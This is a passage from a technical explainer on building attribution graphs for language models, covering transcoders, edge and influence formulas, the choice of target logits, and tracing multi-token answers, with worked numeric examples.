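# Attribution graphs for long prompts and multi-token outputs

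## What an attribution graph is and how it represents token positions

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model took to produce one output token. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe the computation inside a neural network in terms people can follow. The nodes stand for pieces of the input text, recognisable concepts active inside the model, and the output. Each arrow has a number that measures how much one node contributed directly to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

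Researchers developed the method on very short prompts, typically ones like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball". But people use language models on contracts, codebases and conversations with dozens of turns, and they want answers longer than one word. The graph scales badly with prompt length because it has a separate node for every active concept at every position in the text. In the largest dictionary of concepts that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 are active at each position, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields about 235,000 nodes, plus the arrows between them. Long answers are also a problem, because each graph accounts for a single next token and an answer of 200 tokens would need 200 graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson,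 2026) describes the graphs that result from long conversations as cumbersome to inspect.

Both difficulties arise from how the method handles token positions, which follows from how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, handles them.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text is not always divided into tokens the way a reader would expect. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Their tokeniser has a special "Caps Lock" token, so "DAG" was the single token "dag", and one graph could cover it.

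The model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that depends only on which token is at that position. Each layer then adds another vector to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token has a higher probability of coming next.

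Two kinds of layer do the adding. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within a position, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP layer at position 40 can use information from position 39 only if attention has already moved it there.

An attention layer has several heads, each with two separable parts. The attention pattern assigns, for each position, a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The output-value map, or OV map, is a fixed matrix that determines which information travels from a source position and in what form. Each source position contributes its vector multiplied by the OV map and by the attention weight. For a given pattern this operation is linear, and the whole method depends on that linearity.

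### Transcoders

MLP neurons make poor units for a graph, though they are the obvious choice, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated concepts. Representing a recognisable concept also typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a much wider network, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Its units are the features, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what in the residual stream activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also yields features, but it reconstructs its input activations, so it breaks down what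 the model represents at one point and leaves out the MLP's computation. A transcoder covers the step from input to output, so the effect of one feature on a later one no longer has to be traced through many neurons. On models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

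$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Both equations apply at each token position separately, and no transcoder, cross-layer or otherwise, combines information from different positions.

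Cross-layer transcoders are used because models often repeat the same feature across layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders collapse this chain into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In the Copenhagen example, however, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show even if it happens in the original model.

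The cross-layer design also takes more compute to train, since for a model with L layers it needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as the per-layer design. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for 2 million features on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. This training is done once, and later graphs reuse the result. Many published graphs still use per-layer transcoders, and the rest of the procedure works with either.

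### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder produces a replacement model built from features. With 10 million features, the replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only about half of the test cases. Each layer's reconstruction is slightly off, so the next layer starts from an input that is already wrong.

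For a single prompt there is a remedy, the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets out the construction in a few steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record what every MLP layer puts out at every position.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder, and add back the difference between the recorded output and the transcoder's reconstruction, as a fixed vector.
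3. Freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on this prompt.
4. Freeze the denominators of the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, in the same way.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on that prompt, but its error vectors would be wrong for any other prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the features' activation threshold, so the computation between one feature and the next is linear.

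The exact match doesn't show that the transcoder's features capture the model's computation. A transcoder that output only zeros would also match perfectly, because the error vectors would then contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that agreement on the prompt includes whatever computation the method has assigned to errors rather than to recovered features. Agreement also doesn't establish that the two models work by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

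### Nodes, and where they sit

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Position | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one input token | The token's own | None |
| Feature | One active transcoder feature | Wherever it is active | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output that the features miss | That of the MLP output | None |
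| Output | The logit of a candidate next token | The last position | Yes |

Each feature node represents one feature at one token position. If a feature for legal language is active at forty positions in a contract, the graph contains forty nodes for it, each with its own activation and edges. Graph construction does not group these nodes, but analysts can merge them afterwards into a supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as one.

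For example, the graph for the acronym prompt has three main paths to "DAG", which begin at the positions of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features active at "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but they all matter here because the word starts with D. They feed into features that promote saying a D in the right place, located at the end of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. An arrow from the first group of features to the second therefore crosses several positions.

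Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, someone asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph shows features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but can't be used to find what activated them.

### The edge formula

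An edge measures a direct effect: the contribution of a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ that does not pass through any other feature on the way. With per-layer transcoders, the form that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses, the weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; \mathbf{d}_s^{\top}\, J_{s\to t}\, \mathbf{e}_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $\mathbf{d}_s$ its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_t$ the encoder vector of the target. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that links the residual stream at the target's layer and position to the residual stream at the source's layer and position. It is a frozen Jacobian: attention patterns and normalisation denominators count as constants, and so do the MLP outputs. With a cross-layer transcoder the source has a separate decoder vector for each layer it contributes to, and the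 formula sums over them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell})^{\top}\, J_{(c_s,\,\ell)\to(c_t,\,\ell_t)}\, \mathbf{e}_t,$$

with $c_s$ and $c_t$ for the two positions and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ for the two layers. When the source is a token or an error node, its vector takes the place of $a_s\mathbf{d}_s$. When the target is a logit, the direction in the residual stream that raises that logit takes the place of $\mathbf{e}_t$.

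Because everything between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its preactivation, the value it has before the threshold applies:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}.$$

The sum runs over nodes at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. The edges add up to the feature's entire input only because the sum includes the error nodes.

In practice, the software computes edges one target node at a time, without building $J$ as a matrix. It starts from the target's encoder vector and runs a single backward pass through the frozen model, which gives the gradient at every earlier layer and position. The dot product of the gradient at each source with that source's decoder vector gives the edge. Each target needs its own backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features and hence with the length of the prompt.

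### Only attention changes position

The Jacobian hides the part that matters most for long prompts. Written out, it is a sum over all the routes by which a signal could travel from source to target:

$$J_{s\to t} = \sum_{p}\; \prod_{i} \pi_i .$$

Each route $p$ takes one step per layer, and there are two kinds of step. In a residual step the signal stays where it is and $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix. In an attention step a head $h$ carries it from position $c_i$ to position $c_{i+1}$, and

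$$\pi_i = \alpha^{h}_{c_i\to c_{i+1}}\, OV_h ,$$

the attention weight times the head's OV map. There is no third kind, because the freezing has cut the routes through MLP layers. An effect that does run through an MLP appears in the graph as two edges with a feature node between them.

Take a model with one attention head per layer, and a source and target two layers apart, at positions 1 and 3. Five routes connect them:

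- stay at 1, then attention from 1 to 3
- attention from 1 to 1, then from 1 to 3
- attention from 1 to 2, then from 2 to 3
- attention from 1 to 3, then stay at 3
- attention from 1 to 3, then from 3 to 3

All five routes include at least one attention step to a later position, because a route made only of residual steps ends at the position where it began. An edge between nodes at different positions therefore always represents information that attention moved. An edge within one position may also involve attention, since a head can attend to its own position.

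The size of such an edge depends directly on the attention weights. Suppose a source feature has activation 4, the head at position 3 attends to position 1 with weight 0.5, and the source's decoder vector, after passing through the head's OV map, has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's encoder vector. This route contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the target. With an attention weight of 0.05, it would contribute 0.06. The graph treats the weight of 0.5 as fixed and doesn't show why the head attended to position 1, which is a serious gap whenever that is the behavior of interest.

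### Influence

Edges represent direct effects, but most effects in a model involve several steps. For example, the token "Digital" affects "DAG" mainly through the features in between. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by their influence on the output over all paths through the graph.

They begin by taking the absolute value of every edge weight. Then, for each target node, they divide its incoming edges by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$ whose row $t$ and column $s$ contain the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Paths of two edges are then the entries of $A^2$, paths of three edges those of $A^3$, and all paths together are

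$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series is finite because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop. The row of $B$ for the target logit gives each node's influence on that logit. If the graph has several candidate next tokens, a node's influence is the average of its values in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Pruning uses these influence values to remove minor nodes and edges so that a person can read the graph.

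A node's influence on a logit is its share of the total absolute effect, so it has no sign. If one feature raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, each has an influence of one half, although their effects cancel. An influence of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the node raised the logit by 0.6, and the node may have lowered it.

### A toy graph

A graph with six nodes is enough to see the arithmetic. The prompt has three tokens, and the output logit sits at position 3, the last one. Feature $f$ is active at position 1 and feature $g$ at position 3. The shares are already normalised:

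- The logit receives 0.6 from $g$, 0.3 from $f$ and 0.1 from an error node.
- $g$ receives 0.8 from $f$ and 0.2 from another error node.
- $f$ receives everything from token 1.

The edges from $f$ to $g$ and from $f$ to the logit go from position 1 to position 3, so both depend on attention. The edge from $g$ to the logit stays at position 3, and the edge from token 1 to $f$ stays at position 1. Sorting the paths to the logit by their number of edges gives this:

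| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, position 3 | 0.6 | – | – | 0.60 |
| $f$, position 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| Token 1 | – | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Error node into the logit | 0.1 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Error node into $g$ | – | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | – | 0.12 |

$f$ has a weaker direct edge to the logit than $g$ but more total influence on it, because most of $g$'s input comes from $f$. A reader who looked only at the direct edges to the logit would pick the wrong token position as the main source.

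The influences in the column add up to more than 1 because a path that runs through several nodes counts once for each of them. Every path starts at either a token or an error node, since only these nodes have no inputs. The influences of these nodes therefore add up to 1, with 0.78 for the token and 0.22 for the two error nodes combined.

### How much the graph accounts for

The replacement score is the share of influence on the target that traces back to input tokens through features alone, with no error nodes on the path.

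$$R = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of errors}}$$

In the toy graph it is 0.78. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node with inputs, it takes the share of those inputs that comes from features or tokens, and it averages the shares with each node's influence as its weight. The logit has a share of 0.9, $g$ has 0.8 and $f$ has 1. With a weight of 1 for the logit itself, the score is

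$$\frac{1\times 0.9 + 0.6\times 0.8 + 0.78\times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.78} = \frac{2.16}{2.38} \approx 0.91 .$$

The completeness score gives partial credit for every node whose inputs are mostly known, while the replacement score counts only explanations that go all the way back to the prompt.

A graph's completeness and replacement scores can differ considerably. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Path length is the likely reason, since errors compound at each step between the prompt and the answer. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, a chain with two such nodes would preserve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence, and a chain with four would preserve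 0.41.

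## Choosing the output token and the logits to trace from

The software builds an attribution graph backwards from a target that the analyst chooses. The analyst picks which output token to explain, then which logits, or which other quantity inside the model, to use as the target. A node ranks highly only if it affected the target, so if the target didn't depend on the mechanism of interest, pruning and grouping the graph afterwards won't recover it.

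To explain the 41st token of a text, the analyst must start the trace from the logits at position 40, since these score the candidates for the next token. If the 41st token is in the middle of a response, the analyst gives the model the prompt plus the response tokens before it, and all of this text counts as input.

### Finding the token that settles the answer

Most tokens in an answer reveal little about why the model gave it. If a model answers a question about France with "The capital of France is Paris," the first five words mostly repeat the question, and a graph for "of" would show little besides grammar. "Paris" is the first token that depends on knowing the fact. The important token can also come early. If a model answers a question about a contract with "Yes" and then gives its reasons, the token to trace is "Yes," because it is already part of the input when the model writes the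 reasons and limits what can sensibly follow.

A token is usually worth tracing if a plausible alternative at that position would have changed the substance of the answer. For example, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" would change the answer, while replacing "The" with "France's" would only change the wording. The model's probabilities help narrow the search, because a position where one token had nearly all the probability had no plausible alternative.

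Format tokens are also worth skipping. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three options was the year World War II ended, and it replied "Answer: (B)". They traced from "B" because the tokens before it only set up the format.

The same word may appear many times in a long reasoning text, and it matters which occurrence the analyst traces from. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes a graph for a "Wait" at which a reasoning model backtracked while solving a problem about number bases. The graph shows how the reasoning model's computation differs from that of its base model, so it isn't a standard attribution graph. The largest contributors to "Wait" were features that promote backtracking words. Some of the attribution came from earlier backtracking tokens, which is consistent with the model continuing a pattern it had already produced. Tracing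 from the earliest "Wait" is probably better for learning what first set off the backtracking, since later ones may partly be repetitions.

### What counts as one output

The tokeniser determines how much of an answer one graph can cover. The acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" already contains the "Caps Lock" token and the "n", so the single token "dag" supplies the remaining three letters.

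If the prompt had ended at the opening bracket, the next token would have been the Caps Lock token. A graph for that token might explain why the model began to write in capitals, but would not explain why it produced those particular letters. If the tokeniser had split "DAG" into three letters, the graph for "D" would probably have shown the path from "Digital" but little of those from "Analytics" and "Group". Covering the whole acronym would then take several graphs or a joint target, which combines logits at several output positions.

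Although the output is a single token, the graph has some internal structure for its separate letters. Some features promote a D at the start, others promote an A in second place, and others are for "DA" followed by something else. These feed into features for "DAG" as a whole. The graph also contains features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one, because the model has to account for what the prompt already includes. The word "National" has very little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

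The prompt may need to end at a different point in the same name for a different model. Ameisen and colleagues' list of test prompts includes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their research model completes with "SG". The command-line example in Hanna and colleagues' documentation for *circuit-tracer*, written for a Gemma model, ends the same name with "(IAS", so only the G is missing. Before building a graph, it is worth printing the tokens of the expected answer and, where possible, moving the end of the prompt so that the part of interest is a single token.

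### Which logits become target nodes

The model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary at the chosen position, and tracing from all of them would be wasteful. Ameisen and colleagues create output nodes for the most probable tokens, in order, until the nodes cover 95% of the probability or there are 10 of them. They describe the threshold as arbitrary and report that fewer than three logits were enough in the cases they studied.

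*circuit-tracer* follows the same rule. Hanna and colleagues describe it as choosing the ten most likely tokens or those that make up 0.95 of the probability, whichever set is smaller. Both numbers are documented defaults (`max_n_logits` is 10 and `desired_logit_prob` is 0.95), and users can change either one.

In the acronym example, the model gave "dag" a probability of 99.2%, so it was the only output node. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" 65%, which is not enough on its own to reach the required total. If "football" had 25% and "baseball" 6% (both invented figures), the running total would be 65%, 90% and then 96%, so the graph would have three output nodes. If the probability were spread evenly over forty tokens, the limit of ten output nodes would apply, and the graph would cover only a quarter of the probability and omit the other thirty tokens.

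Weighting influence by the tokens' probabilities affects what pruning removes. With the invented figures, take a feature $f$ with an influence of 0.30 on "football" and none on the other two, and a feature $g$ with an influence of 0.15 on "basketball" only:

$$f:\; 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075 \qquad\qquad g:\; 0.65 \times 0.15 = 0.0975$$

Pruning would remove $f$ before $g$, although $f$ has twice as much influence on its own token. Edges into the output nodes are also weighted by probability, since each edge's score is its share of the logit's input times the token's probability. This weighting is sensible for explaining what the model was most likely to write, but not for finding out why an unlikely token was a candidate. In that case, the analyst should make the unlikely token the only target.

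Including several output nodes in a graph doesn't compare them. A feature that raises the logits for "basketball" and "football" equally gets influence through both nodes, so it will rank high even though it doesn't change the difference between the two logits.

### Why logits are centred

A raw logit has no meaning by itself. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

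$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. A feature that raises all logits by 3.0 therefore has no effect on what the model writes, but a trace from the raw logit would show it as a strong contributor.

Centring removes this problem. Each token has an unembedding vector $\mathbf{u}_y$, and its dot product with the final residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ (after normalisation) gives the token's logit. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes, the trace starts from the unembedding vector minus the mean of all the unembedding vectors:

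$$(\mathbf{u}_y - \bar{\mathbf{u}})^{\top}\mathbf{x} = z_y - \bar{z}.$$

The target is now the token's logit minus the average logit. If a feature adds 3.0 to every logit and another 0.5 to "Paris", its edge to "Paris" drops from 3.5 to almost exactly 0.5.

Centring the logits removes only what the entire vocabulary has in common. Suppose a feature adds 2.0 to the logits of 200 capital cities in a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. This raises the average logit by 2.0 × 200 / 250,000 = 0.0016, so the feature's edge to "Paris" only falls to 1.9984. That weight is correct for explaining why the model wrote "Paris" rather than an arbitrary word, but it doesn't help explain why the model wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome".

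### One logit, a difference or a feature

The trace can start from any vector that the model's internal state can be multiplied by. The three usual choices explain different things.

| Target | Vector at the start of the trace | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | $\mathbf{u}_a - \bar{\mathbf{u}}$ | Why token $a$ scored well above the average token |
| Difference between two logits | $\mathbf{u}_a - \mathbf{u}_b$ | Why the model preferred token $a$ to token $b$ |
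| Internal feature | The feature's encoder vector | Why a concept was active at a given position |

The logit difference has a simple meaning, because the denominators of the two probabilities cancel:

$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

Tracing from the difference therefore explains the odds of one token against the other. The average logit cancels too, so centring the logits doesn't change the result. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* accepts logit differences and other functions of the logits as targets.

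Suppose two features contribute to the answer "Paris". One promotes capital cities in general and adds 2.0 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome". The other responds to France and adds 1.5 to the logit of "Paris" only.

| Feature | Effect on "Paris" | Effect on "Rome" | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| France | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Total | +3.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

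In a trace from the "Paris" logit, the capital-cities feature contributes more than the France feature, with 2.0 / 3.5 = 57% of the total. In a trace from the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits, its edge is zero and the France feature accounts for the whole difference. The France feature multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, and the capital-cities feature leaves them unchanged. Both graphs are correct. The model would not have written "Paris" without some tendency to name a capital, but this tendency doesn't explain why it wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome".

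Tracing from the difference cancels only a feature's equal direct effects on the two tokens, so a feature with no direct edge to the difference can still influence it indirectly. If the capital-cities feature supplied 40% of the France feature's input, it would have an influence of 0.4 on the difference along that path.

The basketball prompt is a published example where tracing from a logit difference would be useful. Ameisen and colleagues traced from the logits and found two main paths. One begins at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including basketball and football. The other begins at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, passes through basketball-related features, and has positive edges to the basketball logit and negative edges to the football logit. Tracing from the basketball logit minus the football logit would shrink the general sports path and strengthen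 the Jordan path, because lowering the football logit increases the difference. If a feature added 1.0 to the basketball logit and subtracted 0.8 from the football logit, its edge to the difference would be 1.8.

This also makes an edge to a logit difference ambiguous. In a graph traced from the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit, a feature that raises "Paris" by 1.5 has the same edge as one that lowers "Rome" by 1.5. To tell them apart, the analyst has to look at the edges to the two logits separately.

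The result also depends on the comparison token. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" isolates what identifies the country, while comparing it with "Lyon" isolates what identifies the capital. Comparing it with "the" mostly explains why the model named a city straight away instead of starting a longer phrase. A good comparison token differs from the actual output only in the property being studied. Both tokens should also either include a leading space or lack one, because many tokenisers have separate tokens for the two forms of a word.

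### Starting from an internal feature

A model can represent something without putting it into the next token. In such cases it makes more sense to trace from the feature that represents it, starting at the position where the feature is active. The resulting graph covers only what led up to the feature, so it does not show whether the feature affected the output.

The World War II question shows why this can help. The graph for "B" led back to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", and did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to be active on the correct option. When they activated these features on option C, the model answered "C". Tracing from one of these features at the position of the correct option would be a more direct way to study how the model identified the right year. The step from that feature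 to the letter "B" depends on attention and has to be studied separately.

The target can also be an inactive feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. If a model invents an answer, the important event may be that the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a standard graph omits them because it includes only active features. The analyst can add one by hand and look for the negative edges that kept it below its threshold. It is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues found theirs by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin".

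Transcoder features are not the only internal targets. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept from the model's internal state. A probe has a direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and its score at a given layer and position is

$$S = \boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}.$$

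This score replaces the logit. In one example, a neutral report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with "removed". A graph for "removed" explains the harmless continuation but doesn't directly explain how the model detected the toxic content.

To test whether the choice of target really matters, Palit and colleagues built two graphs for each prompt, one from the probe score and one from the next-token logit. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both, and measured what changed. For the model Gemma-2-2B, with average probe scores of 102.52 for toxicity and 41.87 for truthfulness before any removal, they report these results:

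| Features removed | Change in toxicity score | Next token changed | Change in truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe graph | −61.24 | 0% | −12.03 | 25% |
| Only in the logit graph | −0.70 | 100% | −0.03 | 100% |
| In both graphs | −66.02 | 38% | −38.94 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two targets clearly pick out different features. Tracing only from the logit would have missed features that account for more than half of the toxicity score. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where the shared features matter most to the score and removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features barely changed the truthfulness score. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output rely on separable circuits. Given the truthfulness results,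 that seems too strong as a general claim.

A graph traced from a probe explains the probe's score, even if the probe has learned to detect something other than the intended concept. The most informative feature for Palit and colleagues' sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active on positive and negative ones, so it seems to detect the type of text more than the sentiment. The probe's layer also matters, because features in later layers can't contribute to the score. Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the average score on positive examples rose most from the previous layer.

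### Signs of a poor target

A common problem, visible only once the graph is built, is that the strongest inputs to the logit are features that promote the output word and trace back to little except nearby tokens. Features that promote the output word are normal in late layers. The acronym graph has several, but they trace back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". If they don't trace back to anything informative, the graph shows only that the model was about to write the word. The analyst can then try a logit difference or move the target to an earlier token.

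Tracing from one of the word-promoting features can be unreliable because these features can be very narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In their largest dictionary, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one of the twelve prompts. A graph traced from one such feature may explain a peculiarity of one context and miss most of what led to the word.

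Near-certain tokens are another warning sign. In ordinary text, they often complete a fixed phrase or supply a word that grammar requires. To filter out what they called "boring" tokens from their evaluation on random passages, Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Their published sample includes "coupled" after "the optical fiber 104 is optically" and "summer" after "work in her lab over the".

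The 80% limit is a way to sample from random text and shouldn't be a rule for choosing targets. It would have excluded "DAG" (99.2%), which is a good target because the model had to work out the letters. But high confidence does make a graph harder to check by experiment. The log-odds of a token, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 4.82 for "DAG" and 0.62 for "basketball" (65%). Suppose removing a feature lowers the token's logit by 2.0 and leaves the other logits unchanged. "Basketball" would fall from 65% to 20%, but "DAG" would fall only from 99.2% to 94%. The feature's effect on the logit is the same in both cases, so experiments on confident tokens should measure logits as well as probabilities.

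Low confidence can be misleading too, because the model may be certain of the meaning and undecided only about the word. One of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts is 'The opposite of "small" is ', which their research model completes with "big". If a model instead gave "big" 40%, "large" 35% and "huge" 10%, the difference between the "big" and "large" logits would be a bad target, since it would cancel the features that produce the opposite of "small" and leave only those that affect word choice.

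The default rule handles a few synonyms reasonably well. Each gets its own output node, and features that support all of them keep a high weighted influence. Another option is to treat the synonyms as one outcome and trace from

$$z_{\text{group}} = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{big}}} + e^{z_{\text{large}}} + e^{z_{\text{huge}}}\right).$$

This function isn't linear in the logits, so the trace uses its slope at the observed values. The slope for each token is that token's share of the group's probability, which is 0.47 for "big", 0.41 for "large" and 0.12 for "huge". The trace starts from the average of the three unembedding vectors, weighted by these shares, minus the mean vector as before. A feature that adds 1.0 to all three logits gets an edge of about 1.0, while a feature that adds 1.0 only to the logit of "huge" gets about 0.12. To find out why the model produced an opposite at all, the analyst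 can subtract the logit of "small" from this function.

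## Tracing an answer that is several tokens long

Many answers take several tokens, even a single name such as "Los Angeles". To trace one, the analyst runs the model once on the prompt followed by the answer. With a prompt of $n$ tokens and an answer of $M$ tokens, the logits at position $n$ score the first answer token, the logits at position $n+1$ score the second, and so on up to position $n+M-1$, where they score the last. The input can leave out the last answer token, since no answer token follows it.

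One run is enough because attention never moves information to an earlier position. Adding answer tokens to the input therefore changes neither the model's internal state at the prompt positions nor the edges between nodes at those positions.

The analyst can then trace the answer in three ways:

- Build $M$ separate graphs, each with one answer token as its target.
- Build one graph with $M$ separate target nodes.
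- Build one graph with a joint target, a single number that combines the logits of all the answer tokens.

Before pruning, the graph with $M$ target nodes contains all $M$ separate graphs, because each of them is the part that leads to one target. A joint target keeps less information. Ameisen and colleagues define their pruning for the output at one token position. The formulas below for several positions are derived from their definitions, but Ameisen and colleagues did not test them.

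### Edges to a joint target

Let $\mathbf{v}_m$ be the vector from which the trace for answer token $m$ starts, such as its centred unembedding vector, and let $c_m$ be the position whose logits score that token. A joint target with weights $w_m$ is

$$T = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathbf{v}_m^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{c_m},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{c_m}$ is the final residual stream at that position, after normalisation. Because the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen, the direct edge from a source feature $s$ to $T$ is

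$$A_{s\to T} = a_s \sum_{m} w_m\, \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J_{s\to m}\, \mathbf{v}_m = \sum_{m} w_m\, A_{s\to m}.$$

The edge to the joint target $T$ is the weighted sum of the signed edges to the individual tokens. The same holds for cross-layer transcoders, which only add a sum over layers. A single backward pass starting from all $M$ positions gives every edge to $T$.

Suppose a feature has an edge of 1.2 to "Los" and 0.4 to "Angeles". With a weight of 0.5 on each token, its edge to the joint target is 0.8. An analyst who sees only the 0.8 can't recover the two original edges, since edges of 1.6 and 0 would also give 0.8.

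### Opposite effects can cancel

Influence doesn't add up in the same way, because it uses absolute values. With separate targets, a node's influence on the whole answer is a weighted average of its influence on each token:

$$I_s = \sum_{m} w_m\, B_{m,s}, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

Here the absolute values are taken before averaging, so a negative effect on one token can't offset a positive effect on another. A joint target adds the signed edges first and takes the absolute value only of their sum.

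Suppose a feature $f$ contributes +3 to the logit of the first answer token and −3 to the logit of the next. A feature for the beginning of a place name might do this with "Los Angeles", since "Los" often begins a name and "Angeles" rarely does. Two other features, $g$ and $h$, also contribute. If these direct edges are the only ones and both tokens have a weight of 0.5, the influences are:

| Feature | Edge to "Los" | Edge to "Angeles" | Influence with separate targets | Influence with a joint target |
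|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | +3 | −3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| $g$ | +2 | +2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
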